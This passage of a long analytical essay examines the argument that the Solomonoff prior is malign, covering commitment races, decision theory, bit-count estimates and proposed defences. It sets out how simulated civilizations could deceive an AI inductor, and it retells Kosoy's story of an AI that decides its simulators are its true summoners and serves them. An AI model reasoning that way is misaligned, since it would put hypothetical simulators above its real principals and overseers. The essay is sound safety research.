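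The timing of the bargain also matters. A civilization that doesn't yet know how simple its physics is might gladly agree to equal shares. Once it learns that it is 10 bits ahead of everyone else, it can get 99.9% of the control using almost no resources, so it has no selfish reason to sign. Unless it is updateless, it would have to commit before it found out.

### Commitment races

The pressure to commit early may prevent a good bargain. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Agents who care only about consequences will give in to commitments they already know about, so each wants to commit before it learns what the others have done.

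Civilizations in different universes have no common clock, but Kokotajlo says that "first" doesn't refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and what matters is how much it knows when it chooses. Acausal bargaining makes the race more intense. Many others may be modelling an agent's thoughts and basing their decisions on them, so the agent can't bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought things through.

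In Kokotajlo's example of how this goes wrong, two AIs each commit to resisting and heavily punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where the Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

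Two manipulators could also easily commit to incompatible demands, even if each thinks it is being perfectly fair. Suppose that *A* always values more control over the target universe, while *B* has everything it wants there once it has half. Under the Nash solution, each gets half, which satisfies *B* completely and gives *A* 50% of its ideal. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, *A* gets two thirds and *B* gets one third, so each has two thirds of its ideal. If *A* has committed to demanding two thirds and *B* to demanding half, their demands add up to more than the whole.

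One objection is that such advanced beings wouldn't be so foolish. Kokotajlo replies that they make the commitments before they are so advanced. They would gain as a group by learning more first, but each gains individually by committing sooner. This directly challenges Christiano's account, because he expects civilizations to strike their bargains early, when they know least about their physics, their rivals and what others consider fair. Kokotajlo wasn't certain the problem would turn out to be serious.

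Commitments can also help. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) points out that agents that can make credible commitments could promise to cooperate if and only if the other side has made the same promise. That would remove the incentive to cheat on a bargain among manipulators. But they could also commit to incompatible demands, and a conditional promise is useless until both sides agree on what counts as cooperating.

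*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Manipulators would find the proposal especially hard to follow, because they have to simulate other universes to find their targets and may discover their rivals' commitments in the process.

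If bargaining fails, the prior is still manipulated, because the civilizations go back to competing and ten equal rivals still come out slightly ahead. Punishments could turn that small gain into a loss. Rivals can't attack each other's home universes, but they can use their influence to bring about what the other side likes least in a universe both care about. A civilization that expected this might leave the most contested decisions alone and look for users nobody else had noticed.

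## Ask whether anyone would act on the prior

A civilization that looks for users its rivals have missed may not find any. The estimates of the return so far assume that somebody uses the universal prior to make decisions. If nobody does, even complete control over the prior is worth nothing.

In a 2018 post listed at *Malign Prior Arguments*, Vlad Mikulik questioned whether anyone would act on the prior. Mikulik thought that some short programs probably do contain reasoners who could distort it. But nobody can compute the prior, so hardly anyone would use it in its true form, and a civilization can work this out as easily as we can. If it expects no one to act on the prior, it has little reason to devote much to changing it. Mikulik allowed one exception, an AI that reasons about the prior in the abstract and has to think about manipulators to make its forecast, but is naive enough not to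 worry about them.

Mikulik added that some civilizations might manipulate the prior by mistake, and that some programs might specify a would-be manipulator directly instead of simulating a universe until one evolves. Neither possibility gives a civilization that reasons well a motive to manipulate the prior, and both require extra bits to specify. For example, if only one civilization in a million makes the mistake, specifying one that does takes about 20 more bits.

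Xu also doubts that anyone in our world would act on the prior, and grants in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the argument may not matter here. But manipulators can look for users in any computable universe, so it doesn't matter much to them whether ours has one.

### Universes with more computing power

One reply to Mikulik is that other universes may allow far more computation than ours. Xu imagines a universe where people could start making decisions with a close approximation to the prior as soon as someone thought of it.

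They might run the first *N* programs for *N* steps each and add up the weights of those that have printed the data. As *N* grows, the total rises toward *M*(*x*). But nobody can tell how close it is, and nostalgebraist pointed out that the answer at any point could therefore be badly wrong. If *N* is small, the calculation stops before life appears in any of the simulated universes, so civilizations have no effect on the total. They start to matter only when the calculation runs long enough for them to evolve, learn about the prior and take control of an output channel.

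Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discuss a similar inductor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. If a predictor within those limits is *k* bits long, the inductor's total error exceeds that predictor's by at most about *k* bits. One commenter points out that a time limit would usually rule out our own universe, which is a very inefficient computation. The programs that did well would probably be efficient prediction methods rather than simulated universes. The same limit would rule out most civilizations that need billions of years to prepare.

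Users are worth manipulating in this way only if they have a machine that can run the civilization's whole history, and the civilization has to simulate the users' history. If neither side can take a shortcut, each needs more computing power than the other, which is impossible.

### Whether both sides can be powerful enough

Nostalgebraist's 2024 objection generalizes this problem. No civilization can simulate users who have the exact prior. A civilization could simulate users in a computable universe, but those users have to rely on an approximation. The civilization would then have to influence the approximation, and it isn't obvious that changing its own output would do that.

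Nostalgebraist thinks these civilizations usually couldn't influence a prior that anyone would act on. A method that people use has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it will favor fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe, including all its irrelevant stars and galaxies, may be short, but it is extremely slow. Civilizations therefore can't influence practical methods, even though they can reason about them. They can influence the exact prior, but they can't reason about it well enough to exploit that influence.

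The speed prior is a variant of the Solomonoff prior that also penalises each program by the logarithm of its running time. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, so a civilization that starts printing at tick 10⁴⁰ would be penalised by at least 133 bits. The intended model would be penalised by about 400 bits, using Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ operations for the history of our universe. The best hypothesis would probably be some faster method that doesn't simulate the universe at all.

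Xu thinks that a universe whose inhabitants develop very quickly might still dominate the speed prior. Xu also cites an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a second program and run it. Requiring the second program to be as fast as possible could make the search take longer, so that program may have extra time it could use for manipulation.

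One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post replied that theorists often start from an idealized model and correct its most important errors later. For example, computer scientists learn a lot about how long programs take by studying the worst case, even though it is sometimes unrepresentative. The participant also denied that every practical method favors speed, since physicists accept theories that would take enormous computation to simulate.

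I think the point about physics is the better reply, because a user can believe in a slow universe without running it. Astronomers are confident that our universe is billions of years old, though nobody has simulated its history atom by atom. Another participant pictured the user as an agent with a crude module that reasons about which computable universe the agent is in and acts on the answer, without considering who might have wanted that answer. If the agent thinks running time has no bearing on which universes exist, better reasoning will lead it to give more weight to simple, slow universes, including those that contain manipulators.

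One commenter thought nostalgebraist was basically correct, and blamed the hypothetical situation more than the argument. The conclusion depends on how the users got access to the prior, what kind of approximation they have, and how much anyone else would care about the decisions they make with it. Nostalgebraist's objection largely succeeds if the users mechanically run fast programs. It is much weaker if they reason about the prior, but then civilizations have a motive to influence it only if the users' reasoning tracks what those civilizations actually do.

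### Users who reason about simple universes

Matolcsi considers the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction basically irrelevant, because an oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about what other universes contain, perhaps with the help of a few simulations.

Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of Xu's post that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. An agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to work out what civilizations in simple universes tend to want.

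Kosoy illustrates this with a story about a being who wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned it to save their world. It is so intelligent that it soon knows how, but it keeps wondering why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. The laws of nature don't explain that, but a simulation would, because simulators would be most interested in whoever had the important decision to make. The being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners, and sets out to give them what they want.

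Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy answered that this was only because we don't know the relevant theory, which might explain the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could. That would be impressive evidence, but nobody has such a theory, and an agent without one should probably share the commenter's caution. But if Kosoy is right about the three conditions, there could be far more decision-makers worth influencing than Mikulik supposed.

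### If everyone distrusts the prior

The prior might also have few users because people have heard the argument that it is malign. Xu suggests that how humans reason is evidence of how others will reason. If we conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to make decisions with it, civilizations in other universes may well do the same. If everyone avoids the prior, manipulating it would achieve nothing, so no one would bother.

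This symmetry breaks if some universes don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. Xu's example is a universe with enormous computing power, whose people might start relying on an approximation before anyone thought of manipulators.

Nostalgebraist thought there might be a happier outcome, in which everyone uses the prior and nobody manipulates it. If every civilization is both a potential user and a potential manipulator, and they all reason alike, then a civilization that chooses to manipulate others is in effect choosing to be manipulated too. The participant who described the crude module agreed this could happen. But there might also be worlds of powerful, naive agents who had never learned good decision theory, and they would be easy targets.

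Both outcomes are unstable if each party takes the behavior of the others as given. When nobody manipulates the prior, it is safe to use, so anyone who avoids it gives up good predictions. But civilizations benefit from manipulating the prior when everyone uses it.

A two-player model makes this more exact, though it is only an illustration and none of the writers discussed here proposed it. A user decides whether to rely on a prediction, and a civilization decides whether to manipulate it, without either seeing the other's choice. The user gains *B* by relying on a clean prediction and loses *L* by relying on a manipulated one. The civilization loses *C* by manipulating the prediction and gains *V* if the user relies on the manipulated prediction. We assume that *V* is greater than *C*.

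| | Civilization manipulates | Civilization abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **User relies on the prediction** | User: −*L*. Civilization: *V* − *C* | User: *B*. Civilization: 0 |
| **User ignores the prediction** | User: 0. Civilization: −*C* | User: 0. Civilization: 0 |

In every cell, one of the players would do better by switching. A manipulated user would stop relying on the prediction, a civilization with no one to influence would stop manipulating, the user would start relying on the prediction again, and the civilization would go back to manipulating. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Let *m* be the probability of manipulation and *r* the probability of reliance. The user is indifferent when *B*(1 − *m*) = *Lm*, and the civilization is indifferent when *rV* = *C*, so

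$$m=\frac{B}{B+L},\qquad r=\frac{C}{V}$$

If *B* = 1, *L* = 9 and *C*/*V* = 1/1000, the civilization manipulates 10% of the time and the user relies on the prediction one time in 1000. Users then rely on a manipulated prediction in one case in 10,000, and 999 out of 1000 attempts achieve nothing. Neither side gains on average. So Mikulik may be right that hardly anyone would use the prior, but manipulation could still be fairly common, because success is worth so much more to the civilization than the resources an attempt uses.

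| *B* | *L* | *C*/*V* | Probability of manipulation | Probability of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1/1000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 1/10 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1/1000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/1000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9 | More than 1 | 0 | 100% |

The probability of manipulation depends on what the user stands to gain and lose, not on the resources the civilization needs. If manipulation takes 100 times as many resources, as in the second row, the civilization still attempts it 10% of the time, but users can rely on the prediction 100 times as often. Manipulation stops only when the resources it takes are worth more than the prize.

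A few naive users would be enough to upset this balance. Suppose that a fraction *f* of users always rely on the prediction and that the civilization can't tell which ones they are. If *f* is greater than *C*/*V*, manipulation is worthwhile even if everyone else ignores the prediction. The civilization will then always manipulate, and careful users will always ignore the prediction. With *C*/*V* at 1/1000, two naive users in a thousand are enough. Xu's symmetry therefore requires almost everyone to be cautious. A civilization that could pick out the naive users by simulating them might need even fewer, if the search didn't take too many resources.

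The result also changes if one side can predict the other. If the civilization can see in advance whether a user will rely on the prediction, it will manipulate exactly those who do, so careful users will never rely on it. But if users can work out the civilization's policy before they choose, the civilization does best by committing to manipulate slightly less than 10% of the time. Users then rely on every prediction, and the civilization gains almost a tenth of *V* − *C* on average. In the reasoning case, where users try to infer what civilizations will do, this gives an updateless civilization a stronger motive to manipulate than the original equilibrium does.

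Nostalgebraist's outcome requires civilizations to make the same choice. Suppose every civilization both uses the prior and can manipulate it, and *V* is also 9, so manipulators gain what their victims lose. If all of them rely on the prior and none manipulates it, each gets 1. If all of them rely on it and manipulate one another, each loses 9 as a user, gains 9 as a manipulator and spends some resources on manipulation, so it ends up slightly worse off than if the prior didn't exist. They should therefore refrain from manipulating it. But a civilization in an especially simple universe has little to fear from the others, so this argument gives it much less reason to refrain.

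### Becoming a poor target

Users who want to rely on the prior could try to make manipulating them not worthwhile, but they would have to reduce the manipulator's odds by a large factor. Suppose that the odds favor a civilization over the intended model by a million to one, and that full control of the decision is worth 1000 times the resources needed for manipulation. Manipulation remains worthwhile until the civilization's share of control falls to one in a thousand, so its odds have to fall by a factor of about a billion, or 30 bits. A reduction of only 20 bits would make the odds about even, leaving the civilization with half the control.

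Letting precise historical details determine the version of the prior, as Xu suggests, might achieve this. Civilizations would then lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by concentrating on suitable users. In this example, only a loss of 30 bits would remove their motive.

The choice of details raises a problem beyond Xu's own doubts about simulation and coordination. A civilization that can match the inductor's data exactly has already reproduced much of the history behind those data. If the choice of version depends on the data, the civilization can, with almost no extra effort, work out which one the users chose. Users would do better to base the choice on something they never show the inductor, such as the timing of radioactive decays in a sealed box. If the decays are truly random, even a perfect simulation can't show which version the users got.

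Matolcsi recommends a different defence, weighing each hypothesis by its stakes as well as its probability. While writing about simulations, Matolcsi thought it fairly likely that the writing was itself taking place in a short simulation, and saw a decent chance that a thank-you message would appear in the sky before it ended. But Matolcsi wouldn't have bet $100 on the message appearing, because money is worthless in a simulation that is about to end, whereas in the real world it could help protect humanity's whole future.

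Let *R* be the manipulators' odds against the intended model, *S*ₘ what the user's decision would affect if the manipulators' hypothesis were true, and *S*ₜ what it would affect if the intended model were true. The user should then act as if the odds were

$$R\times\frac{S_m}{S_t}$$

If *R* is 1000 but a million times as much depends on the decision in the real world, the manipulators' effective odds are 1 to 1000. Their influence on the decision falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%, even though the user still thinks the manipulators' hypothesis is almost certainly true. Every factor of 1000 in the stakes cancels about 10 bits of the manipulators' advantage. This could be the stronger of the two defences, since a real decision might affect many galaxies and a simulated one only a small part of somebody's computer.

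A civilization could respond by making the simulated decisions matter more, either by running an enormous simulation or by offering rewards in its own universe. Matolcsi expects that real decisions in large universes would usually still matter more, and regards a reward that the simulators would actually deliver as part of a fair deal. Delivering it would also use more of their resources. But a commenter warns that anyone who takes such offers seriously is open to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Users with bounded values would be safer. Selfish users are harder to protect, because it isn't clear what they have at stake when many copies of them exist, and Matolcsi admits to having no good answer for them.

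Users also need to know which hypotheses involve simulations, since a single overall probability doesn't show how much of it comes from manipulators. One commenter on Matolcsi's post proposes designing the oracle to care only about giving accurate answers to its makers in the real world. That requires defining "the real world" in terms the oracle could apply, and a participant in an earlier discussion of Christiano's argument pointed out that nobody knows how to specify such a filter. Kosoy suspects that any robust defence would have to avoid stating hypotheses in terms of the agent's own observations, so that manipulators no longer gain by explaining why the agent is in such an important position. The commenter who doubted Kosoy's story also doubted that an AI's designers would have such fine control over how it forms hypotheses.

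Weighing by stakes also requires users to know what they value. Christiano accepted that an updateless agent which knew its own values would act as if it were outside the simulation, because its copies there have much more influence. But he thought that every credible proposal for working out what an agent's values should be would still involve something like the universal prior. If an AI tries to learn human values by observing a person, a civilization could make it believe that the person is a simulated being who looks human but wants what the civilization wants. The AI can't dismiss this hypothesis as unimportant, because it doesn't yet know what is important. Users who consult the prior to learn what they should want are therefore the most tempting targets, however carefully they weigh the stakes in their other decisions.

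## Work out how rare the motive could be

Every doubt raised so far about decision theory, values, required resources, rivals or users could reduce the fraction of civilizations that try to manipulate an inductor. But the few that still try might outweigh the intended model, so the size of that fraction matters.

### Turning a fraction into bits

Suppose that civilizations would have an advantage of *A* bits over the intended model if all of them tried. Let *q* be the fraction that does try, counting each civilization by its weight in the prior. Their combined weight then falls by log₂(1/*q*) bits, and the odds between the manipulators and the intended model are

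$$2^{A}\times q=2^{A-\log_2(1/q)}$$

The manipulators keep a net advantage as long as log₂(1/*q*) is less than *A*. If one civilization in a million tries, they lose about 20 bits. A 30-bit advantage then shrinks to 10 bits, which gives odds of about 1000 to 1 in their favor. A 10-bit advantage becomes a 10-bit deficit, so the odds are about 1000 to 1 against them.

| Advantage if all try | One in 10 tries | One in 1000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
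|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100 to 1 for | About even | 1000 to 1 against | A million to 1 against |
| 20 bits | 100,000 to 1 for | 1000 to 1 for | About even | 1000 to 1 against |
| 30 bits | 100 million to 1 for | A million to 1 for | 1000 to 1 for | About even |
| 40 bits | 100 billion to 1 for | A billion to 1 for | A million to 1 for | 1000 to 1 for |

Christiano pointed out in 2016 that if a civilization follows some strategy with a probability of 1/1000, this adds only 10 bits to the description. He thought 10 bits was significant but not a huge deal, and that the real probability was quite a bit higher. Cohen agreed that 10 bits is small compared with the full description of a world like ours. But he warned against treating it as negligible, because the comparison depends on the difference in length between two descriptions, which might also be small.

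Christiano later put the burden of proof on anyone who accepts that the manipulators' hypothesis is *X* bits simpler than the intended model but thinks the intended model wins anyway. That person has to argue that civilizations wouldn't try to influence the inductor even if they needed to act in only one in 2^*X* of their worlds. If *X* is 30, that is about one world in a billion, and it is hard to be so sure about anyone's motives. If *X* is 3, it is one world in eight, and ordinary doubt about whether civilizations would bother might be enough to support the argument.

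*q* is a fraction of civilizations, not individuals. Cohen imagined that one inhabitant in a thousand cares about the prior, and argued that the other 999 wouldn't let this minority reshape things everybody values. If the majority blocks the project, the civilization contributes nothing. If the majority lets the minority use a thousandth of the resources, and that is enough to run the output channels, the civilization may contribute nearly its full weight.

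A rare motive may make the manipulators easier to guard against, even if their hypotheses remain more probable than the intended model. Kosoy suggested confidence thresholds, under which an AI doesn't act on a forecast while some hypothesis with enough probability disagrees. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano replied that such methods fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the intended model has to be within about 30 bits of them. If the manipulators had a 40-bit lead, a motive shared by one civilization in 32,000 would reduce it by 15 bits, to 25. They would still have nearly all the probability, but a very strict threshold could work.

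In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's view that the argument requires manipulation to be fairly common among advanced civilizations. Dai thought the civilizations that do run simulations could run enough to more than make up for those that don't. A trillion simulations would add 40 bits, twice the 20 bits lost if only one civilization in a million has the motive. But picking out one of those simulations would also take 40 bits, which would cancel the gain and leave the 20-bit loss.

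### Cohen's estimates

One commenter on Xu's post wanted at least an attempt at numerical estimates. Cohen made one in his exchange with Christiano. He compared two kinds of program that print data relevant to important decisions. One contains a civilization that chooses to send the data. The other searches possible universes for data that people use to make important predictions, and prints them directly.

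The direct program gets the same advantage as manipulators do from concentrating on important decisions, but it never deceives the users. Both programs have to single out one camera from all the important sources of data, so Cohen left that step out of the comparison.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
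| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total with a civilization** | **96 bits, later 81** | |
| **Direct program for important predictions** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

The ranges are Cohen's 50% confidence intervals for what his estimates would be if he thought about each one for an hour and wrote up his reasoning. He revised the third estimate after Christiano asked what it meant.

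The two rows about what civilizations decide cover the motive, and they add up to 20 bits, or about one civilization in a million. If every civilization wanted to deceive the users, those 20 bits would disappear. The program with a civilization would still take 61 bits on the revised figures, 31 more than the direct program, so the odds would be about two billion to one against the manipulators. With the original 40 bits for controlling the output, they would be 46 bits behind. Cohen's case therefore depends on how hard it is for civilizations to arise before the output begins and then find a way to control it, not on the motive being rare.

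Cohen said that his ranges were fairly correlated. With the lowest figure in every row, including the revised one, the program with a civilization takes 44 bits and the direct program takes 18. Even without the 9 bits for motive, the manipulators are 17 bits behind. With the highest figures, they are 40 bits behind even without the 47 bits for motive. The result would reverse if the direct program took more than 61 bits and the other estimates stayed the same. Although 61 bits is only about the middle of Cohen's range for the direct program, the other estimates would probably be higher too because the ranges are correlated.

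### Christiano's replies

Christiano called the one-in-a-million figure for motive "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible", and said it depended on how many resources the influence took. He also didn't see why Cohen had separated the decision to copy important data from the decision to deceive, since a civilization that copied the data would presumably go on to deceive. Cohen had allowed for civilizations that send accurate data because they think their survival depends on it. If Christiano is right that the two decisions go together, the motive takes only 15 bits, or about one civilization in 33,000.

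Christiano mainly replied that the comparison was unfair, because Cohen's direct program could search across universes while the other program couldn't. A program could also search for a pattern that civilizations build to influence the prior, such as an enormous beacon, and print the message it carries. He thought it extremely likely that such a pattern would be easier to specify than data that someone uses for an important prediction.

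This would largely remove the 15 bits for deciding to copy important data. Civilizations with no interest in the prior wouldn't build beacons, so the program would skip them. It might have to search a billion universes before it found a beacon, but this wouldn't affect the program's weight. A rare motive would then hardly reduce the manipulators' weight.

Cohen agreed that searching for beacons would save a significant number of bits. But the program would still need rules for combining several beacons or choosing between them, and for reading a physical structure as a string of bits. As a very preliminary guess, he put the two searches within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

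The gap is so small that the motive could decide the result. Suppose the beacon search is 10 bits shorter than the direct one. If the program needed the full 20 bits for motive, the manipulators would be 10 bits behind the direct program. If it avoids the 15 bits and needs only the other 5, they are 5 bits ahead, although they also have to compete with civilizations that build beacons and send accurate data.

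Christiano thought that if a channel civilizations control is easier to specify than an important prediction, they would control every important prediction. If the channel is harder to specify, they might take over a few, but only a tiny fraction unless the two were almost equally hard to specify.

### Building the fraction from its parts

Cohen estimated the motive as a whole, but we can also divide it into four parts. A civilization has to accept a decision theory that gives it a reason to act (*D*), have values that count outcomes in other universes (*V*), and judge the project worth its cost (*W*). It then chooses a probability *p* of trying. The fraction is

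$$q=P(D)\times P(V\mid D)\times P(W\mid D,V)\times p$$

where *P*(*V* | *D*) is the fraction with suitable values among civilizations that accept a suitable decision theory, and *P*(*W* | *D*, *V*) is the fraction that judges the project worthwhile among those with both.

As an illustration, let each of the first three be 1/10 and let *p* be 1/32, close to the best probability of trying found earlier for odds of 1000 to 1 and a prize worth the full cost. Then

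$$q=\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{32}=\frac{1}{32{,}000}$$

which is a loss of about 15 bits. A 30-bit advantage would leave odds of about 33,000 to 1 for the manipulators, and a 20-bit advantage about 33 to 1. With a 10-bit advantage, the odds would be about 31 to 1 against them.

Unlike the other three parts, *p*, the probability that the civilization tries, is its own choice and depends on its advantage. In the 10-bit case, the first three parts already use up the lead. A civilization that knew this would either raise *p* above 1/32 or give up.

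Someone estimating these probabilities can easily count the same doubt twice. For example, they might put *P*(*D*) at 1/10 because most civilizations reject acausal reasons, and then put *P*(*W* | *D*, *V*) at 1/10 because a project with no causal effect isn't worth any resources. The second figure should cover only civilizations that accept acausal reasons, so the lack of a causal effect is no longer an objection. If seven in ten of them would find the project worthwhile, the loss from *P*(*W* | *D*, *V*) is about half a bit instead of 3.3 bits.

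Doubts about ability can also overlap with doubts about motive. Wyeth's list of requirements includes both enough computing power to run simulations and a strong desire for influence. Civilizations with too little computing power will often decide that the project isn't worthwhile, so they may fail both tests. Suppose that nine in ten civilizations lack the power, and that the same nine in ten decide the project isn't worthwhile. One in ten then passes both tests. Multiplying 1/10 by 1/10 would wrongly give one in a hundred, because the tests aren't independent.

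Even separate doubts may be linked. Civilizations that accept acausal reasons might be unusually likely to care about other universes, since both involve taking distant, unobservable things seriously. If half of them do, *P*(*V* | *D*) is 1/2 instead of 1/10, and the total loss falls from 15 bits to under 13. But the same civilizations might also be the most likely to cooperate with others and leave the users alone. If only one in a hundred of them would manipulate an inductor, *P*(*W* | *D*, *V*) is 1/100, and the total rises to about 16 bits.

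### Doubts that apply to every civilization

Some doubts apply to every civilization. One is the objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that civilizations can't reason about the prior well enough to exploit it. If this is correct, considering more civilizations won't reveal an exception.

Being 90% sure that no civilization has a reason to try is very different from thinking that nine in ten won't try. Suppose the manipulators would have a 30-bit advantage if every civilization tried. If only one in ten tries, they lose 3.3 bits and still have odds of about 100 million to 1 in their favor. But if there is a 90% chance that none has a reason to try, there is only a 10% chance that the prior is malign. Users who can't tell whether any civilization has a reason should expect manipulators to hold about 10% of the probability, even if the advantage would be 1000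 bits.

Advanced civilizations may disagree about decision theory, as human philosophers still do about Newcomb's problem. In that case, some fraction of them accepts acausal reasons to manipulate, and we can convert that fraction into bits. But if there is a right answer that every sufficiently advanced civilization finds, either all of them have such reasons or none do. A figure of 1/10 would then be our credence that acausal reasons are valid, and multiplying it into *q* would make the argument look much more secure than it is.

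### When one universe is enough

Xu thinks one sufficiently simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence ours is enough to make the prior malign, even if most civilizations are too complicated or not interested. That universe only has to be simpler than the other programs that predict the users' data equally well.

Xu estimates that the data behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, while specifying a universe with civilizations might take only 10 to 1000 bytes. That would leave a program about a million bytes to specify properties that make the universe's inhabitants more likely to want to influence that decision. Specifying a one-in-a-million motive would take only about two and a half of those bytes.

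A commenter objected that the manipulators are competing with the true explanation of the data, which should be much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte was already the length of the shortest program that prints the data. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if the intended model takes a megabyte mostly to specify details that the manipulators' program must also get right, those bits cancel when the two are compared. The manipulators can use only their lead over the intended model to specify a rare motive, and Xu guesses that selectivity gives them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

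Whether any willing universe is likely to be simple enough depends on how many inhabited universes there are at each description length. Suppose one inhabited universe in a million has the motive, and the number of inhabited universes doubles with each extra bit of length, starting from one. We would expect to go through about a million before finding a willing one, so its description would be about 20 bits longer than that of the simplest inhabited universe, which matches the loss from log₂(1/*q*). If the number doubled only with every second bit, the loss would be nearly 40 bits. If there were just one inhabited universe at each length, the first willing one would typically be hundreds of thousands of bits longer, too long to noticeably affect any forecast.

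The conversion also fails when one deterministic universe far outweighs all the others, because its civilization either tries to influence the inductor or doesn't. If we think the chance that it tries is one in a million, then the chance that the prior is malign because of that universe is also about one in a million, however much it outweighs the others.

If the dominant universe involves chance, its civilization might try to influence the inductor in only a millionth of its possible histories, by weight. That universe alone then provides manipulators, with the usual loss of 20 bits, and they outweigh the intended model if the universe's lead over that model is more than 20 bits.
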